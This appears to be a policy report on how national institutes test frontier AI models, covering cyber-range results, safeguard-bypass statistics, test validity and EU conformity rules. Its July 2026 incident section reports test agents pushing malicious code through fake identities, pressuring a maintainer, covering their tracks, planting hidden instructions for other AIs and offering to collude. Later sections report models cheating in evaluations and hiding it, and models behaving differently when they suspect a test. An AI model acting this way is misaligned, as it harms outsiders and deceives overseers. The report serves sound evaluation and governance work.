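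OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 includes AISI's results with their margins of error. Given five attempts at each expert-level task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks at least once, plus or minus 12.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8. These figures are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 would have solved 19 and GPT-5.4 15. With so few tasks, the margins are wide and the two ranges overlap. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall that it had tested on such tasks, but noted that the lead was within the margin of error.

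The range results are even less precise. According to the system card, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), published in May, reports three of ten. A different setup or version could explain the change, but so could luck. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and three in ten with a rate from about 7% to 65%. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, which is often what a government most needs to know, but they are far too few to rank two similar models.

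AISI's first results bear on a dispute about Anthropic's claims. The company had withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) relays the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's results are consistent with the two models being about equal, but they also support Anthropic's basic claim, because both models could do what no earlier model had done.

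### Testing safeguards in a short window

The tests described so far measure what a model can do with its protections weakened or removed. In a safeguard test, testers turn the protections back on and record how often they can still get help the developer says it blocks, and how much skill and time that takes. Before launch, the British institute tested both GPT-5.5's hacking ability and its safeguards. SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get round the safeguards, so it remained unsure how well they would stop a determined person.

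If a safeguard stops all 300 of the testers' independent attempts, it could still fail on others. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. This bound is the failure rate at which all 300 attempts would be stopped only 5% of the time. If the failure rate is p, each attempt has a 1 − p chance of being stopped, so the bound is the solution to (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a close approximation, here 1%.

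If none of 300 attempts succeeds, testers can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. At a rate of 1%, about 1,000 of every 100,000 attempts on a product would succeed. To lower the bound to 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success. If each attempt took an expert 20 minutes, 300 attempts would take 100 hours, or about three working days for a team of four, and 3,000 would take the same team more than six weeks. Automation makes large numbers of attempts practical, but the result then covers only the kinds of attempt that the software makes.

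The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent, which 300 rewordings of one request are not. If the safeguard blocks the first, it will probably block the rest, so the effective number of attempts could be much smaller than 300. Most importantly, the bound applies only to the kinds of attempt the testers made. It doesn't cover a new approach that an attacker invents later, however large the sample.

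Developers' own figures need similar care. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Despite this large improvement, 8.5% of the requests still got past the model's own refusals. If each try were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also monitors use and sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, among other protections, so the public's real exposure should be lower than the refusal rate suggests, but measuring it would require testing all the layers together.

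### Reporting before the launch

A developer benefits most from a finding before launch, when it can still adjust a filter or postpone the release. This is another reason to draft the report early, since testers then mostly need to fill in and check the results. Meanwhile, testers hold secrets that could move a company's share price or help a criminal, so AISI gives each large developer and each test a code name, and staff see only what they need for their work.

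To gain time, the institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier version that closely resembles the final model. But a later version can be much stronger. After its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the institute had tested only the first version, it would have told the government that no model could complete Cooling Tower. SecureBio also tested versions of GPT-5.5 that differed slightly from the released model, and planned to repeat its tests on the final one.

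The public learns less about the results than the developer does. OpenAI's system card includes numbers from the British institute, but only short summaries without numbers from the American one. On biology, the card states that the American centre's tests "did not indicate a broad increase" in capabilities relevant to national security, compared with the helpful-only version of GPT-5. Further details may have been too sensitive to publish, but without the number of tasks or the scores, outsiders cannot judge how large an increase the centre could have detected.

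### The Trends Report and what has overtaken it

A single pre-release test measures a model at one point in time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AISI published in December 2025, tracks how capabilities changed over two years of testing on more than 30 systems. It focuses on leading language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI divided cyber tasks into four levels of difficulty, from tasks a technically minded non-expert could do to those requiring an expert, and compared models with PhD-level scientists at writing laboratory procedures. It also tracked skills a model would need to act on its own, using tasks that included simplified versions of copying itself and doing AI research.

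Testing the same skills repeatedly gives governments an idea of how long they have to prepare, but the estimates have gone out of date quickly. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need, and counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of about 16 minutes. By February 2026, AISI had lowered its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even this faster trend.

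These estimates have weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. By May 2026 the best models could solve nearly all the tasks, so the set can no longer measure how much better the next model is. Even with the limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. The upward trend is much better supported than its exact speed. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures how models do on software work in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over a similar period.

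AISI found that open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by six to ten months on cyber tasks through most of 2025. In the summer of 2026, it reported that the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it and the American centre found that another open model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models. If the gap holds, when a developer keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, the public has about half a year before open-weight models have the same ability.

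AISI built tougher ranges to address the shortage of hard tests. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. Zero Energy has stronger defences than earlier ranges and, unlike them, contains no weaknesses planted for the attacker to find.

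AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that both OpenAI models had taken control of the protected part of the network in every completed run, with no human help. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, which suggests that the range was hard and that the change in ability was large. By the same reasoning as for safeguards, 12 successes in 12 runs mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Both models were already public when the institute announced the results, so the announcement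 was more a warning to network owners than a check before release.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Running such a test now costs an evaluation body far less than building a range that the next model won't immediately solve.

The result has limits. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's own security features, and no person or AI system was responding to the attack. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. By mistake, the range's router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. However, the models could have been more effective with a bigger budget, better scaffolding or a human partner. Zero Energy has superseded the cautious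 conclusion of April 2026 that models mainly threatened weakly defended networks, but the models have not been tested against an alert security team.

### The July 2026 incident

*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the UK government's announcement of the Trends Report, said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. It described early signs of autonomy only in controlled experiments. Seven months later, models being tested at the institute attacked real people's software.

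To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them as agents, 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. The agents had open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions outside the task, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

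In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might follow them. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts that later agents found and used.

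The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the agents' activity had gone unnoticed for three days because nobody was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI found no evidence that the activity caused real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

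The institute had given the agents internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or act against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits, but some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they treated it as a fictional exercise.

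Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, which is higher than the overall rate of ten in 122. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of 35. The other five models didn't misbehave in any of their 44 combined runs, but by the zero-failure calculation, their true rate could still be almost 7%. All of these rates come from one difficult task with an open connection and no filters, so they don't predict how often the models would misbehave in ordinary use.

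A week before the incident, Britain's AISI had reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Anthropic also found four incidents in cyber evaluations that an outside partner had built for it. In those evaluations, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. AISI, by contrast, had allowed internet access on purpose, having decided with earlier, weaker models that the risk was acceptable. It admitted that it had not revisited this decision quickly enough.

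### How testing practice changed

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months, longer than the few weeks it usually gets with each model. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the changes it considered necessary and could resume most testing, though some security work remained. Any new model that reached the institute in August or September therefore had to wait for those tests or go without them.

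Staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default, and finer controls limit what an agent can reach. The institute has also added live monitoring that can block actions outside the task. Test designers should now assume that a capable model may go beyond its instructions, limit in advance what it could then do, and check that the model can solve the task in the intended way. These precautions are sensible, and the last should also improve the tests, since a task with no legitimate solution measures little except how a model reacts to being stuck.

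Restricting internet access during a test protects outsiders, but the model may score lower than it would in criminal hands, because a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers could supply approved tools and copies of websites inside the range, but they would have to guess beforehand what the model will need.

AISI also began testing for this kind of misbehaviour directly, in simulations. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than OpenAI's previous models. Pre-release tests can now examine what a model does without being asked, as well as what it can do on request. Unrequested behaviour is harder to measure, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In April 2026, an agent in one of AISI's closed test environments worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity,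 despite precautions.

The follow-up to the July incident has run into this problem. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because they were better trained or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If greater awareness explains the improvement, a government can learn very little from the models' good behaviour in the test about how they will act after release.

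## How test methods are validated

A test can support a legal or release decision only if it measures the right thing, with a known error, and another laboratory would get a similar result. Validating a test method means showing that it meets these conditions. An institute that advises a developer in confidence can manage with less validation, because they can discuss a doubtful score and rerun the test. But if a score forces a company to delay a product, the company will pay lawyers and scientists to look for faults in the test.

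The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the EU, notes this requirement. Internal validity concerns whether the score reflects the model's ability, and external validity concerns whether that ability carries over to real use, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

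### Five properties of a sound test

Repeatability means that a laboratory gets similar results when it runs the same test on the same model again. This is difficult with language models because their output is partly random. Testers can set the randomness to zero, but the International Network warns that answers still vary, for instance because of how a provider's computers group requests. A single attempt is therefore a poor measurement. Claude Mythos Preview finished AISI's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts, so a tester could hope to repeat the success rate but not the outcome of any one attempt.

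Reproducibility is stricter because a different laboratory, with its own staff and equipment, has to get a similar result. Two institutes testing the same open-weight model may end up with slightly different versions, because companies that host such models sometimes compress the weights or limit how much text the model can take in. Software faults can also weaken a model without anyone noticing. The network advises evaluators to run a few tasks first and compare the scores with published ones.

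A test has construct validity if its score reflects the ability or risk it is meant to measure. A multiple-choice virology test, for example, measures whether a model recognises correct facts. A high score is only indirect evidence that the model could coach someone through laboratory work, which is the risk in question.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows a way of checking this from the social sciences. In the simplest version, a model's score on test j is

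xⱼ = λⱼθ + εⱼ

where θ is the hidden ability, λⱼ is how strongly the test depends on it, and εⱼ covers everything else, such as confusing wording or luck. One test can't separate θ from ε. With several tests, an evaluator can check whether models that do well on one hacking test also do well on the others, which is convergent validity. Hacking scores should also follow each other more closely than they follow scores in, say, history, which is discriminant validity. If they don't, the hacking tests may only be measuring how good a model is in general.

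Benchmark designers often seem not to define what they want to measure or justify their test's construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on benchmarks, recommends that they do both.

Coverage is how much of the relevant risk the tasks test. A cyber evaluation with only website attacks could be repeatable and accurate and still provide no information about attacks on power stations.

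Measurement uncertainty is the range of true values that are consistent with a result. AISI reported margins of error with its hacking results for GPT-5.5, but NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars. The right margin depends on the claim. If a regulator only wants to know how a model did on 100 particular questions, the choice of questions adds no error. It does add error when the regulator wants to know how the model would do on questions of that kind, because a different sample of 100 could give a different score.

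NIST's report AI 800-3 shows how to estimate this second, more general accuracy with a statistical model that also estimates the difficulty of each question. NIST applied the method to 22 leading AI models on three popular benchmarks, and in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that saves computing time by continuing a test where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

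### Two laboratories and one model

Suppose two laboratories each draw 100 independent tasks from the same large pool and test the same model. One reports a success rate of 62% and the other 48%. Each score has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. Because the laboratories drew their tasks independently, the variances add, and the standard error of the difference is

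√(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.48 × 0.52/100) ≈ 0.070

or about 7 points. If both laboratories were measuring the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap of more than about 13.7 points (1.96 standard errors) only one time in twenty. The gap here is 14 points, so it is just beyond chance at the 95% level.

This justifies an investigation, but little more. The 95% interval for the true gap runs from less than one point to almost 28. Among twenty pairs of perfectly matched laboratories, about one pair, on average, would show a gap this large by chance.

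A regulator that had set a limit of 55% could not tell from these results whether the model exceeded it. One laboratory's score is above the limit and the other's is below it, and each has a margin of error of almost 10 points. To narrow the margin to 3 points, a laboratory would need more than 1,000 tasks.

The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent. If each set of 100 consisted of 20 basic tasks in five variants, and results on variants of the same task had a correlation of 0.5, the set would carry as much information as 33 independent tasks. The standard error would rise to about 12 points, and chance could easily explain the gap. If the laboratories had used the same 100 tasks, they could compare their results task by task. If the model succeeded on 17 tasks only at the first laboratory and on three only at the second, the scores could still be 62% and 48%, but the standard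 error would be about 4 points, and chance would be a poor explanation for the gap.

The laboratories then have to examine their set-ups. A good first step is to run each other's tasks. If both laboratories score lower on the same batch, that batch was harder. If the same laboratory scores lower on both batches, the cause is probably its set-up, such as a lower token limit, a weaker scaffold or a filter left on.

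The way a laboratory counts success can matter even more. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on a task has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. If one laboratory reports the first figure and another reports the second, both are correct, but a reader would think they had tested different models.

One laboratory may also have tuned its prompts on the same tasks it used for its reported results. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and reporting results only on the remaining 20–30%. With 100 tasks, that leaves about 25 for the final score, which gives a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A small test set therefore can't support both thorough elicitation and a precise result.

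### What a metrology institute adds

Specialists in metrology, the science of measurement, routinely deal with disagreements like this one. France's LNE, which is both a metrology institute and a testing laboratory, brings that experience to AI through INESIA. Metrologists certify a weight by linking it to a national standard through an unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty. AI evaluators can't do this yet, because no unit of hacking ability exists. LNE can still contribute the discipline that metrologists developed around such chains.

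Metrologists draw up an uncertainty budget, a list of every source of error with an estimate of its size. For two laboratories testing the same model, the budget would include the choice of tasks, variation between attempts, marking mistakes and differences in how each laboratory runs the model. Metrologists also organise comparisons in which several laboratories measure the same object without seeing each other's results.

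An open-weight model would suit such a comparison, since every laboratory can download an identical copy that nobody can later change. Laboratories could agree on its score and retest it before testing each new model. A laboratory that got a different score would know that its own set-up was at fault.

A good research group could do all this, but it has less reason to. Researchers get credit for new tests and surprising results, and very little for repeatedly running an old test to see whether the result has changed. A metrology institute's reputation depends on measurements that other people can rely on, including years later in a dispute, so it keeps written procedures and records.

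The American centre is part of NIST, a metrology institute that sells reference materials, calibrates instruments and accredits laboratories in other fields. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme to test AI models on data they cannot have seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that handle images as well as text. A neutral body is well placed to hold secret test data, since a developer has to trust that its competitors haven't seen it.

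Metrology's methods can be too slow for testing AI models, though. Comparisons between laboratories can take many months, and the best models are already too capable for AISI's main set of cyber tasks. A fixed list of questions may be too easy by the time anyone has validated it. Validating the procedure for drawing, running and scoring tasks would probably be better, because laboratories could then replace the tasks without repeating the validation.

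### How the form of a question changes a safety score

An uncertainty budget for AI tests should include question format. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same questions with and without a list of answers to choose from, in 4,400 evaluations. Without the list, measured safety rose by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test used for comparison, fell by 9.2 points. An evaluator therefore couldn't correct for format by adding the same number of points to every test score.

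Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while an AI judge marked the open ones. The gap between the two formats therefore reflects the whole procedure and doesn't show that the models became safer. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.2 the least sycophantic model in one format and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. This is a problem for regulators, because two competent laboratories could each choose a reasonable procedure and reach different verdicts.

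Gringras's main study, with 60,112 scored evaluations of six models, compared direct questions with three scaffolds. Two scaffolds changed average safety by less than 2 points. The third split each question into parts for separate copies of the model and lowered measured safety by 7.3 points. This scaffold's effect varied widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a release decision on a single combined safety score. The estimated reliability of such a score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with an interval from 0 to 0.88.

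Scoring errors can be larger than any of these effects. While trying out commercial scaffolds, Gringras found that a fault in the software that read the answers had created a false gap of 48 points. The fault was noticed only because someone compared the raw answers with the scores.

Gringras built the study's testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, so an independent team needs to repeat the work with a different model, as Gringras requests. The questions also concern bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal, so the results may not apply to tests of dangerous abilities, such as capture-the-flag tasks, which have no answer options to remove.

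### What public benchmarks leave out

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well public benchmarks cover the risks in the EU code of practice. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks to the code's 13 capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and nine propensities, such as making things up. They first checked the model's labels against those of human experts on 597 questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

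| Topic in the EU code | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

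On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about hallucination and 31.2% were about reliability. A question can count towards more than one topic.

Construct validity is doubtful even where there are many questions. Most of the hallucination questions are exam questions from MMLU, and a wrong answer may show only that the model didn't know the subject. The study also found 813 questions on "misalignment with human intent". Most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories, and a model could answer them all correctly and still act against its user's wishes.

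The study also has limits. Nearly nine in ten questions come from just two benchmarks, MMLU and the bias test BBQ, and the researchers left out coding benchmarks. The AI sorter made some mistakes, so counts as small as 17 and 31 are approximate. Counting questions also undervalues long tasks, since AISI's 32-step network attack would count as one item.

The study's results show that a developer could not demonstrate compliance with the code by quoting its scores on these public benchmarks. This doesn't mean that nobody tests for the gravest risks, because the study didn't examine the evaluation bodies' own tests, which cover hacking and biology in much more depth.

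### When a model cheats

Cheating threatens internal validity because a model can earn a high score without having the ability the task is meant to measure. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model it had checked sometimes tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations. AISI defines cheating as trying to reach the goal by a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a computer that isn't the target. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

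The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and gives a cheating rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI takes this to suggest that the details of a model's training matter.

AISI used another AI model to read the records of each run. It refined this monitor to reduce false alarms and tested it on known cases of cheating, but the monitor may have missed some attempts, so the measured rates are minimums. Asking the models about the cheating was less reliable, because their answers did not consistently disclose it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

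AISI staff also read the records for its published capability results. To AISI's knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, though it acknowledges that this covers only cheating it could detect. The checks take time, which is short before a launch, and they don't always make the result reliable. For example, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The British and American institutes have published joint advice on such checks, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Its worked example is a tool that searches the records of hacking tests for refusals. A refusal has the opposite effect to cheating, since a model that declines a task it could have done looks weaker than it is. A certifier therefore needs the test records as well as the score.

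### When a model recognises a test

A test has less external validity if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) measures this suspicion by counting how often a model mentions, without prompting, that it might be in a test, and by asking models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The count misses models that notice the test but don't say so. Asking shows that a model can tell the difference, but not that it does so unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that leading models, when asked, distinguish such records at rates well above chance.

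The effect of test awareness on behaviour is less certain. OpenAI and the research group Apollo altered a model's reasoning and found that it took more covert actions when they suppressed thoughts about being in a test, and fewer when they added such thoughts. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) treats this as direct evidence that awareness changes measured safety. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* also cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, and an earlier study in which the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Evaluators could not calculate a general correction from these results.

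*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control simulated robots, suggests how large the error could be. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reasoning showed that it suspected a test, it acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes, compared with 39% when it showed no suspicion. If suspicion caused the whole difference and the model suspected a test half the time, the measured rate would be about 32%, and the rate in real use would be 39%. But suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test where the right answer might be to refuse, then decided that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid and did so.

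More realistic tests would help only up to a point. The British case study notes that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in real life, so a model could reasonably suspect it is being tested, however well the designers disguise the test.

Tests of behaviour are the most affected when a model suspects it is being tested. If the model is careful because it thinks someone is watching, the test measures how it behaves under observation rather than how it behaves in ordinary use. Tests of ability are more robust, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can, whether or not it suspected a test. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have held back.

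### NIST AI 800-2 and other guidance

The main American guidance on these questions is still a draft, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which CAISI released on 30 January 2026. It covers tests that software can run and score, for both language models and AI agents. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The guidance is voluntary and intended for technical staff at companies and outside evaluators. NIST acknowledges that automated tests can't meet every objective, but considers them especially useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

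NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March and asked which practices were established and which were emerging. It had apparently not issued a final version by early December. NIST's list of the centre's notices doesn't include one, though the list is incomplete, and the International Network's July guidance still cites the draft.

The network's guidance builds on AI 800-2. The network's members completed the guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It gives practical advice on elicitation and record-keeping, but covers only automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, expert assessments, tests of how a model tends to behave and trials with human participants, and it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Many of the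 most important findings before a release come from these kinds of test. The network warns that automation can distort the choice of what to test, because evaluators may come to favour whatever a machine can easily score.

Other documents will fill some of these gaps. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for organisations that want to design their own assessments. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) discusses methodological problems in uplift trials and possible solutions. NIST's draft on uplift dates only from 24 November, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

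### What a certifier could rely on now

A certifier has to state that a product meets a requirement. For a dangerous ability, the requirement will usually be negative, for example that a model can't plan an attack or that users can't get it to help with one. Existing tests are much better at proving that a model can do something dangerous than that it can't. GPT-6.2 Astra beat AISI's hardest cyber range in every run, and a second laboratory could in principle repeat the test and read the records. If the model had failed every time, that would not have ruled out success with more tokens or a better scaffold.

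| Method | What it can show | What a certifier would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice benchmarks | How models compare on the same questions | Evidence that the score predicts harm, and that the questions haven't leaked |
| Automated hacking tasks and cyber ranges | That a model can carry out a particular attack | Matching results from a second laboratory, and tests against alert defenders |
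| Expert probing | How a model could help with a realistic plan | Repeats by other experts, since most scenarios get only one trial |
| Trials with human participants | Whether a model gives people extra help | An agreed design, and enough time before launch |
| Attacks on safeguards | That a particular weakness exists | Some limit on the success of attacks that nobody has tried |
| Tests of unrequested behaviour | What a model does in a simulation | Evidence that it acts the same way when it doesn't suspect a test |

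None of these methods yet meets the standard for certifying that a model is safe. Automated hacking tests come closest, because software can score them and other laboratories can rerun them. They could support a decision to hold back a model's release sooner than a decision to approve it.

Certifiers in other fields also use imperfect tests. A crash test reproduces only a few kinds of crash, but people accept it because everyone uses the same procedure and cars that do well tend to protect their passengers. An AI certifier could also set a fixed procedure. It might require two laboratories to draw several hundred secret tasks each, give the model an agreed token budget, and show with 95% confidence that its success rate is below a set limit. A developer would know what it had to pass, and a court could check whether the laboratories had followed the rules.

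Such a procedure would deal with most of the statistical problems, but it would certify only that the model had passed. AI evaluators have few records of real harm to check their results against, whereas crash-test designers can use records of real accidents. A developer could also train its model to pass, and a model that recognised the procedure could deliberately underperform. The certifier would need to change the tasks often and keep testing models after their release to find out whether the score predicted anything.

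## Conformity assessment in EU law and the part national bodies can play

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a company shows, before it sells a product, that the product meets the legal requirements. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI systems, under Article 43, but not for general-purpose models. People often confuse the two because the same law covers both and a high-risk system may run on a general-purpose model. A company that sells software for sorting job applications has to complete the assessment before launch, but a company that releases a new general-purpose model does not, however capable the model is, and no European authority certifies that model as safe.

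*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) describes two ways for a system to count as high-risk. It can be part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product. Or it can serve one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III of the Act, which include biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. A general chatbot normally belongs to neither group.

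### What model developers have to do instead

Under the Act, the provider of a general-purpose model is the company that puts it on the market. Article 53 applies to all such providers. With some exemptions for open-source models, they must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The providers do this testing and judge the results themselves.

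The EU's code of practice is optional, and developers may show that they comply with the AI Act by other suitable methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes. If the developer of a systemic-risk model signs the code, it sends the AI Office a report that describes the model and its evaluations and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the EU market, but the developer doesn't have to wait for approval. The AI Office can question the report, and the Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

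The code also requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, unless the model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, which are a weak basis because public benchmarks cover so little of the most serious risks.

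Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, could eventually replace the code as the usual way to comply. Once they cover the duties in Articles 53 and 55, a developer that follows them will have a "presumption of conformity", so a regulator that doubts its compliance will have to show what is wrong. The code doesn't give developers this presumption, but for now it is the most detailed account of what the Commission expects.

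A conformity assessment can still reach a model through a product built on it. Suppose a small company builds its job-application software on an OpenAI model. The small company is the provider of the high-risk system and has to show that the system is accurate, but it knows little about the model inside. Article 25(4), whose amended text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information and technical access OpenAI will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model.

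A national body's published test results might help the small company, but they mostly cover risks that fall under Article 55, such as whether the model could help someone attack a corporate network. The requirements for high-risk systems concern how well the product does its intended job, how securely it runs and how people oversee it.

### Systems that a company builds on its own model

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026. The new Article 75(1) makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of two groups of systems. One consists of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on a model from the same corporate group. ChatGPT is an example, since OpenAI makes both the product and the model. The other consists of systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, whoever made the model. Four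 kinds of own-model system remain with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- systems that police or border authorities provide, and some that financial institutions provide;
- systems for the administration of justice.

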